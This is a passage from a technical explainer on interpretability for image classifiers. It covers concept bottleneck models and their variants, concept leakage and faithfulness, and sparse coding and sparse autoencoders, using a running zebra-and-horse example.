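On the knees, the bottleneck did not increase error, and the sequential model needed about a quarter of the images to match the standard network. On the birds, the bottleneck increased error by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points. Radiologists use the ten knee concepts directly to assign the grade, so those concepts may contain more of the information the task requires.

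The bottlenecks also recognised the concepts more accurately than linear classifiers trained on the standard network's activations. On the bird images, the linear classifiers got 9.3% of the concepts wrong, compared with 3.4% or less for the bottlenecks. TCAV relies on the same kind of linear classifier, so this result is a reason to train a network on the concepts when the important ones are known in advance.

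To simulate an expert, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concept values with the labelled ones. Correcting just two knee concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird classifiers also improved substantially, but only after several corrections, partly because the researchers corrected the concepts in random order. They corrected related concepts together, so one answer about wing colour set every wing-colour score.

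The bird results are optimistic because the simulated expert never makes a mistake and all birds of a species have the same concept labels. For example, if more than half of the crows in the dataset have black wings, every crow gets that label. The knee labels, by contrast, describe each X-ray individually.

The most accurate model before correction was not always the most accurate afterward. The independent knee model was slightly worse than the others without help but the best once all ten concepts were correct, which makes sense because its head had learned from correct concepts. A joint knee model with $\lambda$ at 0.01 got slightly worse when the researchers corrected its concepts, since its scores did not match them well. Corrections also helped less with a linear head than with a three-layer one, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

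"Concept Bottleneck Models" also tests whether bottlenecks rely less on backgrounds than standard networks do. Each bird species was pasted onto its own type of scene for training, and the scenes were reshuffled for testing. The standard network then misclassified 62.7% of the birds and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. Several species share each concept, so the encoder had learned "black wing" against many backgrounds. The advantage might not hold for a different set of concepts or a different kind of change.

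### What the bottleneck guarantees

The head receives only the concept scores, so two images with the same scores always get the same prediction. If the head is linear, the explanation consists of the same terms that the head adds to compute its output. For the zebra in the shade, stripes contributed 0.6, legs contributed 0.9 and the constant subtracted 2.5. Calculating these contributions doesn't require a gradient or a choice of layer.

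The guarantee covers only the second stage. The encoder is usually a deep network, and the design doesn't explain how it got 0.2 for "striped" from the pixels. It may have responded to grass or to the outline of a horse. A user can draw a heat map for the concept score, but it will have the same weaknesses as one for a class. The scores can also carry information beyond the concepts they name, which is called leakage.

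### Getting concepts without hand labels

The bird dataset labels each of its 11,788 photographs for 112 concepts, about 1.3 million labels in total. Few datasets have concept labels on this scale, so later designs start from a trained backbone (the part of a network that turns an image into an activation) and get the concepts from another source.

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, freeze the backbone and use the same concept activation vectors as TCAV. They train one vector per concept, usually from 50 pairs of images with and without it, which can come from an unrelated dataset. If $a$ is an image's activation and $v_j$ the vector for concept $j$, the concept score is

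$$s_j = \frac{a \cdot v_j}{\lVert v_j \rVert^2}.$$

They then train a sparse linear head on these scores, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.

In the pooled zebra network, a horse on grass might have the activation (0, 1), with no stripes. The clean vector (1, 0) gives it a "striped" score of 0, but the contaminated vector from the safari album, (0.6, 0.8), gives it 0.8. In a post-hoc bottleneck, a contaminated vector becomes part of the classifier, whereas in TCAV it only distorts a report about the classifier.

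Accuracy depends on whether the concepts suit the task. With eight concepts that dermatologists use, the bottleneck nearly matched the original network at separating malignant from benign skin lesions, scoring 0.947 against 0.963, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gap was wider on another collection of lesions (0.736 against 0.821), although Yuksekgonul and colleagues count both results as matching the original network. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using 170 general concepts lowered accuracy from 70.1% to 52.0%.

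If example images are hard to find, CLIP can supply the vectors. CLIP encodes images and text in the same space, so its encoding of the word "stripes" can serve as the concept vector. With 527 such concepts, accuracy on CIFAR-100 recovered to 60.0%. The method works only if the backbone is CLIP's own image encoder, and CLIP is less reliable for specialised terms such as "blue-whitish veil", a sign of melanoma.

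In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extend the idea to any backbone. They ask GPT-3, a language model, to list each class's most important features, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. They then filter out phrases that are too long, too similar to a class name, near-duplicates of one another or hardly present in the training images.

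CLIP scores every training image against every remaining phrase. Oikarinen and colleagues freeze the backbone and train a linear layer on top of it so that each unit's output rises and falls with CLIP's scores for one phrase. They cube both sets of values before comparing them, so the images with the strongest scores count most. They then drop any concept the layer cannot reproduce well and train a sparse head on the rest.

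The label-free concept bottleneck model was the first concept bottleneck model to scale to ImageNet, using 4,505 concepts. It reached 71.95% accuracy, compared with 76.13% for the standard network. A standard network with an equally sparse final layer scored 74.35%, so sparsity accounts for 1.78 of the 4.18 percentage points lost and the concepts for the rest.

CLIP's scores are a weak point because the scores of related concepts tend to rise together. *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) found that "tail" scores high even for photographs that show only a cat's face. To avoid this problem, *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) replaces CLIP's scores with detections. It also starts with phrases from a language model, but then uses Grounding DINO, a program that finds objects matching a written description, to draw a box around each feature it finds. A concept gets the label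 1 if the detector finds it with enough confidence and 0 otherwise.

The method trains a concept layer on these labels, usually on top of a pretrained backbone, then freezes that layer and trains a sparse head. Some of the training images are crops of a single bounding box, labelled only with that box's concept. The method automatically drops concepts that the detector never finds, such as "loud music".

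The labels are also limited because Srivastava and colleagues run the detector only on phrases proposed for the image's true class. If the language model suggested "striped coat" for zebras but not for tigers, every tiger image would be labeled 0 for it. The concept layer would then learn something closer to "striped like a zebra", because the concept labels depend partly on the class label.

| Design | Frozen | Trained | Source of the concept labels |
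|---|---|---|---|
| Original bottleneck | nothing | encoder and head | people, for every training image |
| Post-hoc, with example images | backbone | concept vectors and sparse head | a small labelled set for each concept |
| Post-hoc, with text | CLIP's two encoders | sparse head | CLIP's encoding of each phrase |
| Label-free | backbone and CLIP | concept layer and sparse head | phrases from a language model, scored by CLIP |
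| VLG-CBM | detector and, usually, backbone | concept layer and sparse head | phrases from a language model, located by a detector |

These later designs have linear heads, so a user can also edit the classifier itself. While setting "striped" to 1 corrects one photograph, deleting the weight between "snow" and "husky" changes the prediction for every snowy picture.

### Buying accuracy back

Bottlenecks lose accuracy when the concepts leave out information the task needs. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) includes a test with six yes-or-no concepts for 256 classes of celebrity photographs. Six yes-or-no answers allow only 64 combinations, so no head could distinguish all 256 classes from those answers alone.

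Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues give each concept a vector instead of a single number. For every image, the network computes one vector $v^+$ for the concept being present and another, $v^-$, for its being absent. It estimates the probability $p$ that the concept is present and passes the mixture to the head:

$$v = p\,v^+ + (1-p)\,v^-.$$

If $v^+$ is (3, 1), $v^-$ is (0, −1) and $p$ is 0.2, the head receives (0.6, −0.6) for "striped". A user who corrects $p$ to 1 changes this input to (3, 1). During training, the researchers make such corrections at random so that the head learns to respond to them.

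These models matched or beat standard networks in accuracy, and corrections improved their accuracy more than that of ordinary bottlenecks. But the score the user reads no longer determines what the head receives. Another zebra with the same $p$ might have the vector (3, −2) for "striped" and get a different prediction, and the second number has no named meaning. Corrections also depend on vectors that the network computes from the image, and these vectors may be poor if the image is unusual. *V-CEM* (2025) reports that, on noisy images, corrections helped these models less than they helped its own variant.

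A side channel is a cruder solution that lets some information reach the prediction without passing through the concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues first train their bottleneck, freeze it, and then fit a second linear layer $r$ to the errors that remain:

$$S = f(s) + r(a).$$

Here $s$ is the list of concept scores and $a$ is the backbone's full activation. On CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy from 52.0% to 68.0%, close to the original 70.1%. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes another version, in which a single head receives the concept scores and the activation side by side.

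The guarantee about the head then no longer holds. Suppose a side channel lowers the logit for the zebra in the shade by 2. Correcting "striped" raises the logit by 2.4, as before, but only from −3.0 to −0.6, so the model still rejects "zebra". The side channel may itself be responding to the missing stripes, and the user cannot correct it. Koh and colleagues warned of this in 2020, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that unlabelled extra units made corrections much less effective.

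Yuksekgonul and colleagues reply that their side channel mostly changes predictions that the bottleneck gets wrong, and that anyone can switch it off to check. They concede that it may dominate the prediction when the concepts are inadequate, which is when people would want to add a side channel.

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) change the training without adding unnamed inputs. They train an unrestricted linear classifier on the same backbone, then train the bottleneck's head to match that classifier's logits as well as predict the labels. This narrows the accuracy gap between the two, but it cannot supply information that the concept scores lack.

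### Using fewer concepts

A head with thousands of concepts is hard to inspect even if every concept has a name. Developers often show only the five largest contributions, but the remaining concepts may still determine the prediction. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each bird species, 49% of the label-free model's predictions changed.

They prefer to limit the head during training, with the limit measured by the number of effective concepts, which is the average number of nonzero weights per class. With five concepts per class on ImageNet, VLG-CBM scored 73.15% and the label-free design scored 60.30%. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) instead arranges the classes in a tree and gives each branching point its own short list of concepts, so a prediction depends mainly on the lists along its path.

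A fixed limit on the number of concepts can be too low. When Kazmierczak and colleagues compressed 226 bird concepts into eight combined ones, accuracy on 200 species was only about 34%, and the best competing method using eight concepts did little better.

Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, let the task decide the number. They start with a frozen backbone and 8,192 unnamed candidate concepts from a sparse autoencoder. They also train a small unrestricted classifier, the teacher, on the same backbone. Their method then builds a bottleneck by adding one concept per round:

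1. Predict the teacher's outputs from the concepts chosen so far, and find the images with the largest errors.
2. In those images, find the regions that the teacher uses and the bottleneck does not.
3. Collect the candidate concepts that are active there, and add the one that best accounts for the remaining error.
4. Retrain the head, and stop when the bottleneck is about as accurate as the teacher or no longer improves.

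The score in step 3 is $\lVert c_j^\top R \rVert / \lVert c_j \rVert$, where $c_j$ lists the candidate's activations over all images and $R$ contains the remaining errors. Suppose the errors for three images are 2, 0 and 0. A concept active only in the first image scores 2, while one equally active in all three images scores $2/\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.15. Concepts therefore score higher if they are active only where the bottleneck fails.

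The table gives the number of concepts kept and the difference in accuracy from the teacher, averaged over three runs.

| Images | Classes | Concepts kept | Difference from teacher (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, easily distinguished objects | 10 | 34 | +0.3 |
| Dog breeds | 10 | 37 | −1.8 |
| Machines | 15 | 110 | +0.3 |
| Animals and machines | 20 | 76 | −0.3 |
| Flowers | 102 | 166 | +1.1 |
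| Skin lesions | 7 | 447 | −2.2 |

The number of concepts depends more on the difficulty of the task than on the number of classes. The bottleneck needed fewer than two concepts per class for the flowers, but 447 in total for the seven kinds of skin lesion, where it still fell short of a teacher that was itself weak. The results also depend on the candidate concepts. The bottleneck was 12.4 points behind the teacher before Stammer and colleagues adapted the sparse autoencoder to the skin images. Choosing concepts at random instead of by the procedure above raised the average number from 145 to 231 and widened the average gap from 0.4 to 2.1 points.

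The final head can also stop before it has used every concept. During its training, Stammer and colleagues repeatedly cut off the list of concepts at a random length, so the head learned to predict from the first few as well as from all of them. It reached 90% confidence after two concepts for an image of a gorilla, but needed 14 to reach 95% for a polar bear.

The method copies the teacher, including any shortcut the teacher has learned, and it cannot select a concept that the sparse autoencoder never found. It also reverses the original order of work by naming the concepts last, using an automated system that runs experiments on each one. That system named one Imagenette concept after a fuel nozzle, although several of the images that activated it more plausibly showed a chainsaw handle. A person can check 34 names for such mistakes fairly quickly, but an expert would need much longer to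 check 447 names for patterns in skin.

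## Accurate bottlenecks whose concepts do not mean what they say

The head of a concept bottleneck model works with numbers, not names, so a wrong name costs it no accuracy. Suppose someone adds a bottleneck with two scores to the pooled zebra network. The score named "four-legged" is really stripe + grass, and the score named "hoofed" is really stripe − grass. With head weights of 1.25 and 0.75,

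$$1.25\,(\text{stripe}+\text{grass}) + 0.75\,(\text{stripe}-\text{grass}) = 2\,\text{stripe} + 0.5\,\text{grass},$$

which is the original zebra logit for every possible image. Weights of 0.25 and −0.75 reproduce the horse logit in the same way.

This bottleneck classifies exactly as well as the original network, but its explanations are wrong. The zebra photograph has pooled values of (1, 1), so it scores 2 for four legs and 0 for hooves, and the explanation attributes the whole logit of 2.5 to four legs. A user who knows that zebras have hooves might raise "hoofed" to 1, which would raise the logit to 3.25. But scores of 2 and 1 correspond to pooled values of (1.5, 0.5), so the user has actually increased stripes and reduced grass.

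Leakage occurs when the head uses information in the concept scores other than the concepts they are named for. It can happen even when the scores are right. Suppose a "striped" score is 0.9 for zebras on grass and 0.8 for zebras on sand. Both scores correctly indicate stripes, but the head can use the difference to distinguish grass from sand. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) traces leakage to soft scores like these, which can take any value instead of only yes or no.

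### One concept that predicts too much

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues exposed leakage by training models to grade knee X-rays using only one of the ten concepts, then comparing them with a predictor given that concept's true value. If a model's concept score held only information about that concept, the model should not do much better than the predictor.

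The jointly trained models did far better, with a typical error between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on the concept, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for the predictor. A joint model with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42, so a single score contained nearly as much information about the grade as all ten together. Sequential and independent models had errors much closer to the predictor's, because their encoders never train on the grade. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only kind that works as intended.

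*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that the training objective allows this, because it rewards each score for predicting its concept but does not penalise the score for containing other information. In the worst case, one score could encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective.

One test of this used MPI3D, a set of images whose contents researchers can control, and concepts that barely help predict the class. Two designs that pass only yes-or-no concept values to the final classifier reached 24.2% accuracy. An ordinary bottleneck reached 99.9%, so roughly three quarters of its accuracy came from information that the concepts do not contain. Its concept scores also retained some information about a property unrelated to the class, which shows that information can leak into the scores even when it does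 not help predict the class.

### Random concepts

Post-hoc bottlenecks freeze the backbone, so the encoder can't learn to pass extra information through the scores. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that this does not make the concepts meaningful, because even random directions can preserve what the head needs. Their argument makes three assumptions:

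1. The activations have $d$ entries but lie in a flat subspace with only $m$ dimensions, so that $a = Uz$, where the columns of $U$ span the subspace and $z$ holds $m$ coordinates.
2. The original classifier is linear, with logits $Wa$.
3. The concept scores are $c = \sigma(Pa)$, where $P$ is a random matrix with $K \ge m$ rows, one per concept, and $\sigma$ is a function that can be undone.

Undoing $\sigma$ gives $Pa = PUz$. Since $PU$ is random and has at least as many rows as columns, it almost certainly determines $z$, and $z$ determines the activation. A head can therefore recover the original logits exactly:

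$$Wa = W\,U(PU)^{+}\,\sigma^{-1}(c),$$

where $(PU)^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, the matrix that undoes $PU$. The zebra example is the case with $m = K = d = 2$. If $\sigma$ leaves the scores unchanged, as in the experiments below, the head only has to be linear.

Real activations probably lie near a curved surface instead of a flat one. A related theorem then applies if the head is flexible enough, and the number of random concepts needed grows in proportion to $m$ but only logarithmically with $d$. Srivastava and colleagues had already proved that the expected error of random concepts falls to zero as their number approaches $d$, but far fewer may be enough under the newer argument.

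Schmalwasser and colleagues then built such bottlenecks for bird images, two datasets of small photographs and the synthetic Elements images. As they added random concepts, accuracy approached that of the classifier without a bottleneck, and a decoder could reconstruct the activations more closely. Bottlenecks with trained concepts were only slightly more accurate than those with the same number of random ones.

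Tapli and colleagues obtained a similar result when they trained linear bottlenecks on 100 ImageNet classes, using either random strings of letters or terms from Roman law as the concepts. Both reached over 85% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for an unrestricted linear classifier. They point out that two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to one, so the concept layer may make no difference to the prediction.

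Because a linear bottleneck reduces to a single linear layer, accuracy cannot distinguish good concept names from bad ones, at least when there are enough concepts. With only a handful, the bottleneck does restrict which predictions are possible. The names may still be right, since a bottleneck whose two scores really measured "stripe" and "grass" would reduce in the same way.

To make accuracy more informative, Tapli and colleagues added a ReLU inside the concept encoder. Using random strings as concepts then lowered accuracy by about 25 points, to about 60%. Guessing would score 1% on this task, so even a nonlinear bottleneck can perform far better than chance with meaningless concepts. With sensible concepts, the nonlinear model scored 82.3%, or 85.5% when it also learned from the unrestricted classifier's outputs.

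They also propose checking a list of concepts before training. A vision-language model scores how well each phrase matches each image, and the entropy of the 100 highest scores measures how evenly the matches are spread. Lower is better, and the maximum is about 4.61. The sensible list for ImageNet scored 3.66, and random strings scored 4.57. For birds, however, the human-made attributes scored 4.31, not much better than the 4.49 for phrases about Roman law.

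### Two ways to learn a false concept

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested whether concept scores match their names, which accuracy does little to show. They used single-shape Elements images in 36 classes, where the correct rule from concepts to classes is known, and compared the usual trained head with a fixed head that applies this rule. The fixed head works only if each score measures the concept it is named after.

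| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained head | Class accuracy, fixed head |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, visually different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels, 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3, another vision-language model | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

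The trained head was almost perfect in every row, which hid large differences in the quality of the concepts.

Concepts can be false because the probe set contains a different kind of image from the task's, a problem that also affects TCAV. The concept classifiers in the second row were 98% accurate on the abstract patterns used to train them but only 77% accurate on the task's images. To predict such drops, Schmalwasser and colleagues train another classifier to tell the concept images from the task's images. The more easily it separates them, the less the concepts should transfer. This measure requires no concept labels for the task, and its correlation with the actual drop was above 0.9 on Elements and above 0.85 for bird photographs and a general concept collection.

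The other source is consistent labelling errors. Suppose the zebra network's training set contains equal numbers of zebras on grass, zebras on sand, horses on grass and horses on sand, with pooled (stripe, grass) values of (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). If a program flips a random quarter of the "striped" labels, the zebras' labels average 0.75 and the horses' 0.25. The best linear fit is then 0.25 + 0.5 × stripe, which is less sharp than before but still depends only on stripes. If the program instead labels every grass picture "striped" and every sand picture "not striped", half of the labels are wrong and the fitted score equals the grass value.

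Schmalwasser and colleagues prove more generally that labelling errors do no harm if they are uncorrelated with every entry of the activation. Random flips don't quite meet this condition, because they always move a label away from its true value, but in the example they shrink the score without changing its direction. In the paper's tests, the errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO were all correlated with the activations, on both birds and Elements.

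The Grounding DINO result needs careful interpretation because each picture shows one object with one colour, shape and texture, so most concepts are absent. A predictor that nearly always predicts "absent" can have high concept accuracy and still be useless to the fixed head. The detector also learned from natural photographs, so it may do much better on birds than on geometric shapes. Grounding DINO had the highest average correlation of the three labelling programs even though its bottleneck did worst with the fixed head, so the correlation needs to be read together with the size of the errors.

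False concepts and leakage are separate problems. In the first row of the table, the concepts were perfect, but a leakage measure showed that the trained head still used extra information in the scores. The fixed head cannot use this extra information, but it fails if the concepts are false.

### Looking at the wrong part of the bird

A concept score can also match its label for the wrong reason. When Margeloiu and colleagues drew heat maps for concept scores, the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg. This happened with both independent and joint training, but they warn that heat maps may be poorly suited to bottleneck models.

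Covering parts of the image is a more direct test. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) blacked out either the part of the bird that a concept refers to or an unrelated part. The concept scores, which range from 0 to 1, changed by an average of 0.113 when they covered the relevant part and 0.107 when they covered the unrelated one. The two changes were also almost equal for a label-free bottleneck (0.053 and 0.052). In one example, the model still predicted the tail's colour after they covered the tail, presumably from the head and body.

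The bird labels make this more likely because every bird of a species has the same ones. A network that recognises the species from the head can predict the tail colour without using the tail. Raman and colleagues prove that when concepts are strongly correlated, a predictor can accurately predict one concept from the others alone. The gap was wider (0.144 and 0.095) on photographs of everyday scenes, where the concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons.

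They also made pictures in which the shapes at different positions were independent. In these pictures, covering the relevant shape changed a seven-layer model's scores by 0.5, while covering another shape changed them by only 0.05, so the model mostly used the right region. Carefully chosen pixel changes elsewhere in the picture could still completely reverse its concept predictions, though such pixel patterns are unlikely to occur in ordinary images. Training on more varied combinations of concepts made the scores depend less on the rest of the picture.

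### When leakage matters

Leakage can make up for concepts missing from the list, so someone who only wants the predicted class has little reason to object to it. It does harm when people use the concept scores as explanations or correct them by hand.

When a user corrects a concept score, the correction also removes any other information that had leaked into the score. If a user changes "striped" from 0.8 to 1 for a zebra on sand, the head loses the information that the zebra is on sand and may even treat the new value as evidence of grass. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting several concepts could increase an ordinary bottleneck's error, even though every correction was true. On a set of animal photographs where all the models leaked little, corrections worked about equally well for each model.

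### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the head. The zebras on grass and on sand then both get a 1, so their scores no longer differ. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, report that a jointly trained bottleneck with such hard concepts classified 65.0% of birds correctly, and one with soft concepts 70.8%. On animals, the figures were 85.3% and 87.6%.

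Rounding a score to yes or no does not guarantee that it has the right meaning, since it can respond to grass as easily as to stripes. Several hard scores together can also encode a class. In the same bird experiments, an impurity score that measures leakage within individual concepts was 4.31 for the hard model and 4.69 for the soft one, which is little improvement for a loss of almost six points.

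Almudévar and colleagues instead add the missing term to the training objective. For yes-or-no concepts, it penalises the squared distance between a score and a fixed target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Scores close to these targets can carry little other information, and the targets are also the values a user enters to correct a concept. The table compares ordinary bottlenecks with those trained under the strongest penalty. Leakage here is the share of uncertainty about relevant but unlisted properties that the scores remove, beyond what the concepts explain.

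| Images | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, penalised | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

Accuracy should fall on MPI3D in a bottleneck without leakage, because the concepts hardly predict the class. The result on CIFAR-10 is less encouraging, since the penalty lowered accuracy by more than three points and removed almost no leakage. A weaker penalty lowered accuracy only slightly on the three photograph datasets, and it made corrections more effective on CIFAR-10 and the bird dataset.

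Galliamov and colleagues penalise the mutual information between the image and the concept scores, which measures how much the scores reveal about the image. They report lower leakage with little or no loss of accuracy. For the soft joint model on birds, the impurity score fell from 4.69 to 2.00 while accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.6%. On a dataset of everyday objects, accuracy rose from 79.7% to 86.0%.

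The penalty may not work for the reason they give. Some of the ordinary models retained less information about the image than the penalised ones, the opposite of what the penalty should produce. The starting accuracy was also low compared with the 80.1% that Koh and colleagues' joint model reached on the same bird dataset in 2020. The penalty may have helped partly by improving training in general.

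Srivastava and colleagues leave the scores alone and change how models are compared. Because random concepts become more accurate as their number grows, they compare bottlenecks at an equal number of effective concepts per class (NEC). The zebra network shows why a low NEC helps. Suppose a zebra detector may use only one score. The stripe value is enough, because it is 1 for all zebras and 0 for all horses. Neither meaningless score is enough, because stripe + grass is 1 for both a zebra on sand and a horse on grass, and stripe − grass is 0 for both a zebra on grass and a horse on sand.

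A low NEC does not help if the labels themselves reveal the class. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaces every concept name in VLG-CBM with meaningless text and shows examples in which the model still predicts correctly from one or two concepts. This happens because of the class-dependent labelling described earlier. The detector may sometimes report a nonsense phrase from the zebra list in zebra pictures, but it is never run with that phrase on horse pictures, so the phrase's score comes to indicate zebras. Checking every phrase on every image prevents this but requires many more detector runs.

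## Sparse coding and sparse autoencoders: finding concepts without labels

Sparse coding learns concepts from the data, whereas TCAV and most concept bottlenecks start with a list supplied by people or a language model. It looks for a large set of directions, called atoms, such that a weighted sum of only a few of them comes close to any given input. The full set of atoms is called the dictionary.

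### A few atoms at a time

The method is older than deep image classifiers. In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, used it to study why cells in the brain's primary visual cortex respond to edges at particular positions and angles. They approximated each small patch of a photograph, $x$, by a sum of atoms $d_k$ with weights $z_k$, and looked for the atoms and weights that minimise

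$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_k z_k d_k \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k S(z_k)$$

on average over many patches. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that grows when a patch's code, its list of weights, spreads over many atoms, and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy. Olshausen and Field tried three penalties with similar results. One was the absolute value, $S(z) = |z|$, which makes the second term the L1 penalty used in much later work.

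Training alternates between finding the best code for each patch and adjusting the atoms slightly to lower the average error. After about 400,000 presentations of 16 × 16 pixel patches, most of the 192 atoms were small edges at various positions and angles, although the program had been given no definition of an edge. They were much like the patterns that the brain cells respond to. Olshausen and Field also ran the program on artificial images they had built from known patterns, and it recovered those patterns even when they overlapped. That check is reassuring because nobody knows the correct dictionary for a real network.

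### More concepts than dimensions

When people apply sparse coding to a classifier, $x$ is an activation instead of a patch of pixels. The main reason to do this is superposition, which makes individual neurons (single entries of the activation) polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so if a network with two channels represents three concepts, some of their directions must overlap.

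Suppose the zebra network has also learned to recognise reeds, which are green and form stripes, and represents them with the direction (0.6, 0.8). (The safari album's "striped" vector had the same direction, but here it represents reeds.) The stripe channel now responds to both zebras and reeds. This overlap does little harm if only a few concepts are present at once, and a space with hundreds of dimensions has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions.

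*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) states this picture's assumptions: there are many more atoms than dimensions, any two atoms overlap little, and each input activates few atoms. The paper stresses that a dictionary can satisfy all three without containing concepts a person would recognise.

A dictionary with more atoms than dimensions is overcomplete. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, point out that its atoms can't all be linearly independent, so the same input has more than one exact code. For example, if the atoms are (1, 0) for stripes, (0, 1) for grass and (0.6, 0.8) for reeds, the codes (1.2, 1.6, 0) and (0, 0, 2) both reconstruct the activation (1.2, 1.6) exactly, the second because 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). The L1 penalty is 2.8 for the first code and 2.0 for the second, so the second, which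 uses only reeds, gives the lower objective.

That is the right answer if the photograph shows reeds. But a zebra in tall grass could produce exactly the same activation, and its code would also be "reeds", because the penalty depends only on the activation. Sparse coding assumes that one common pattern is a more likely cause than two others occurring together.

### One pass instead of a search

Sparse coding in its original form has to solve for the code anew for each input. Olshausen and Field ran an iterative search for every patch, and Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, note that choosing the best few components exactly is intractable in general. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with an encoder, a trained layer that computes the code in one pass. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of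 Vision Models*, use the standard form:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and the matching column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its atom. The two $b$ terms are learned constants. Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$, where $\lVert z \rVert_1$ is the sum of the latents' absolute values. Training needs activations but no labels. The atoms must have a fixed length. Otherwise training could halve the penalty by halving every latent and doubling every atom, without making $z$ sparser.

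The encoder is fast but less flexible than a search. Reeds at (0.6, 0.8) lie halfway between stripes at (1.2, 0) and grass at (0, 1.6). Before the ReLU, a latent is a weighted sum plus a constant, so its value for the reeds is the average of its values for the stripes and the grass. If the latent is off for both, both values are zero or negative, and so is their average. So no such latent can be on for the reeds but off for both the stripes and the grass, a restriction that a search over codes doesn't have.

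### Ways to keep the code sparse

The L1 penalty has two well-known side effects. It shrinks even the latents that should be active, because it grows with their activation. With only the reeds atom active, the loss for the activation (1.2, 1.6) is $(2 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = 2 - \lambda/2$. For $\lambda = 0.2$, the code is 1.9 instead of 2. The penalty can also leave dead latents, which never activate and waste part of the dictionary.

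TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latents for each input. This also helps with the reeds, because whether a latent is kept now depends on the values of the others. If the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each atom, reeds at (0.6, 0.8) give 0.6 for stripes, 0.8 for grass and 1.0 for reeds, so keeping only the largest gives the correct code. Stripes at (1.2, 0) give 1.2, 0 and 0.72, so keeping only the largest is again correct.

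A fixed $k$ allows a crowded street and a plain wall the same number of latents. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so a complicated image can use more latents than a simple one. After training, a fixed threshold usually replaces this batch-wide selection, so that one image's code doesn't depend on the others. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and passes any value above it unchanged, which avoids the shrinkage. Its training penalises the number of active latents instead of the size of their activations.

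The table shows what these rules do to two inputs whose three latents start at (5, 4, 1) and (2, 0.5, 0.3).

| Rule | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU after L1 training, with a constant of −1 | (4, 3, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| TopK, one latent per input | (5, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| BatchTopK, one latent per input on average | (5, 4, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1.5 | (5, 4, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |

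Matryoshka autoencoders change the training objective instead. The first few latents in an ordered list must reconstruct the activation on their own, then a longer part of the list must do so, and so on up to the full dictionary. In large dictionaries, a general concept such as "dog" tends to split into breeds. The early latents of a Matryoshka autoencoder have to stay general because they must reconstruct the activation without the later ones.

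A hard limit can also be combined with a penalty. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) kept the TopK rule but, in one version, added a penalty on the values of latents that the rule did not select for an image but did select for another image in the same batch. The latents became more selective, while reconstruction hardly changed.

### CRAFT, a smaller relative

Non-negative matrix factorisation also builds activations out of a few parts, but with a small dictionary and no encoder. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, apply it to one class at a time. They collect the images that the network assigns to the class, including its mistakes, cut random crops from them and compute the crops' activations. With one crop per row of the matrix $A$, they solve

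$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - U W^{\top} \rVert^2.$$

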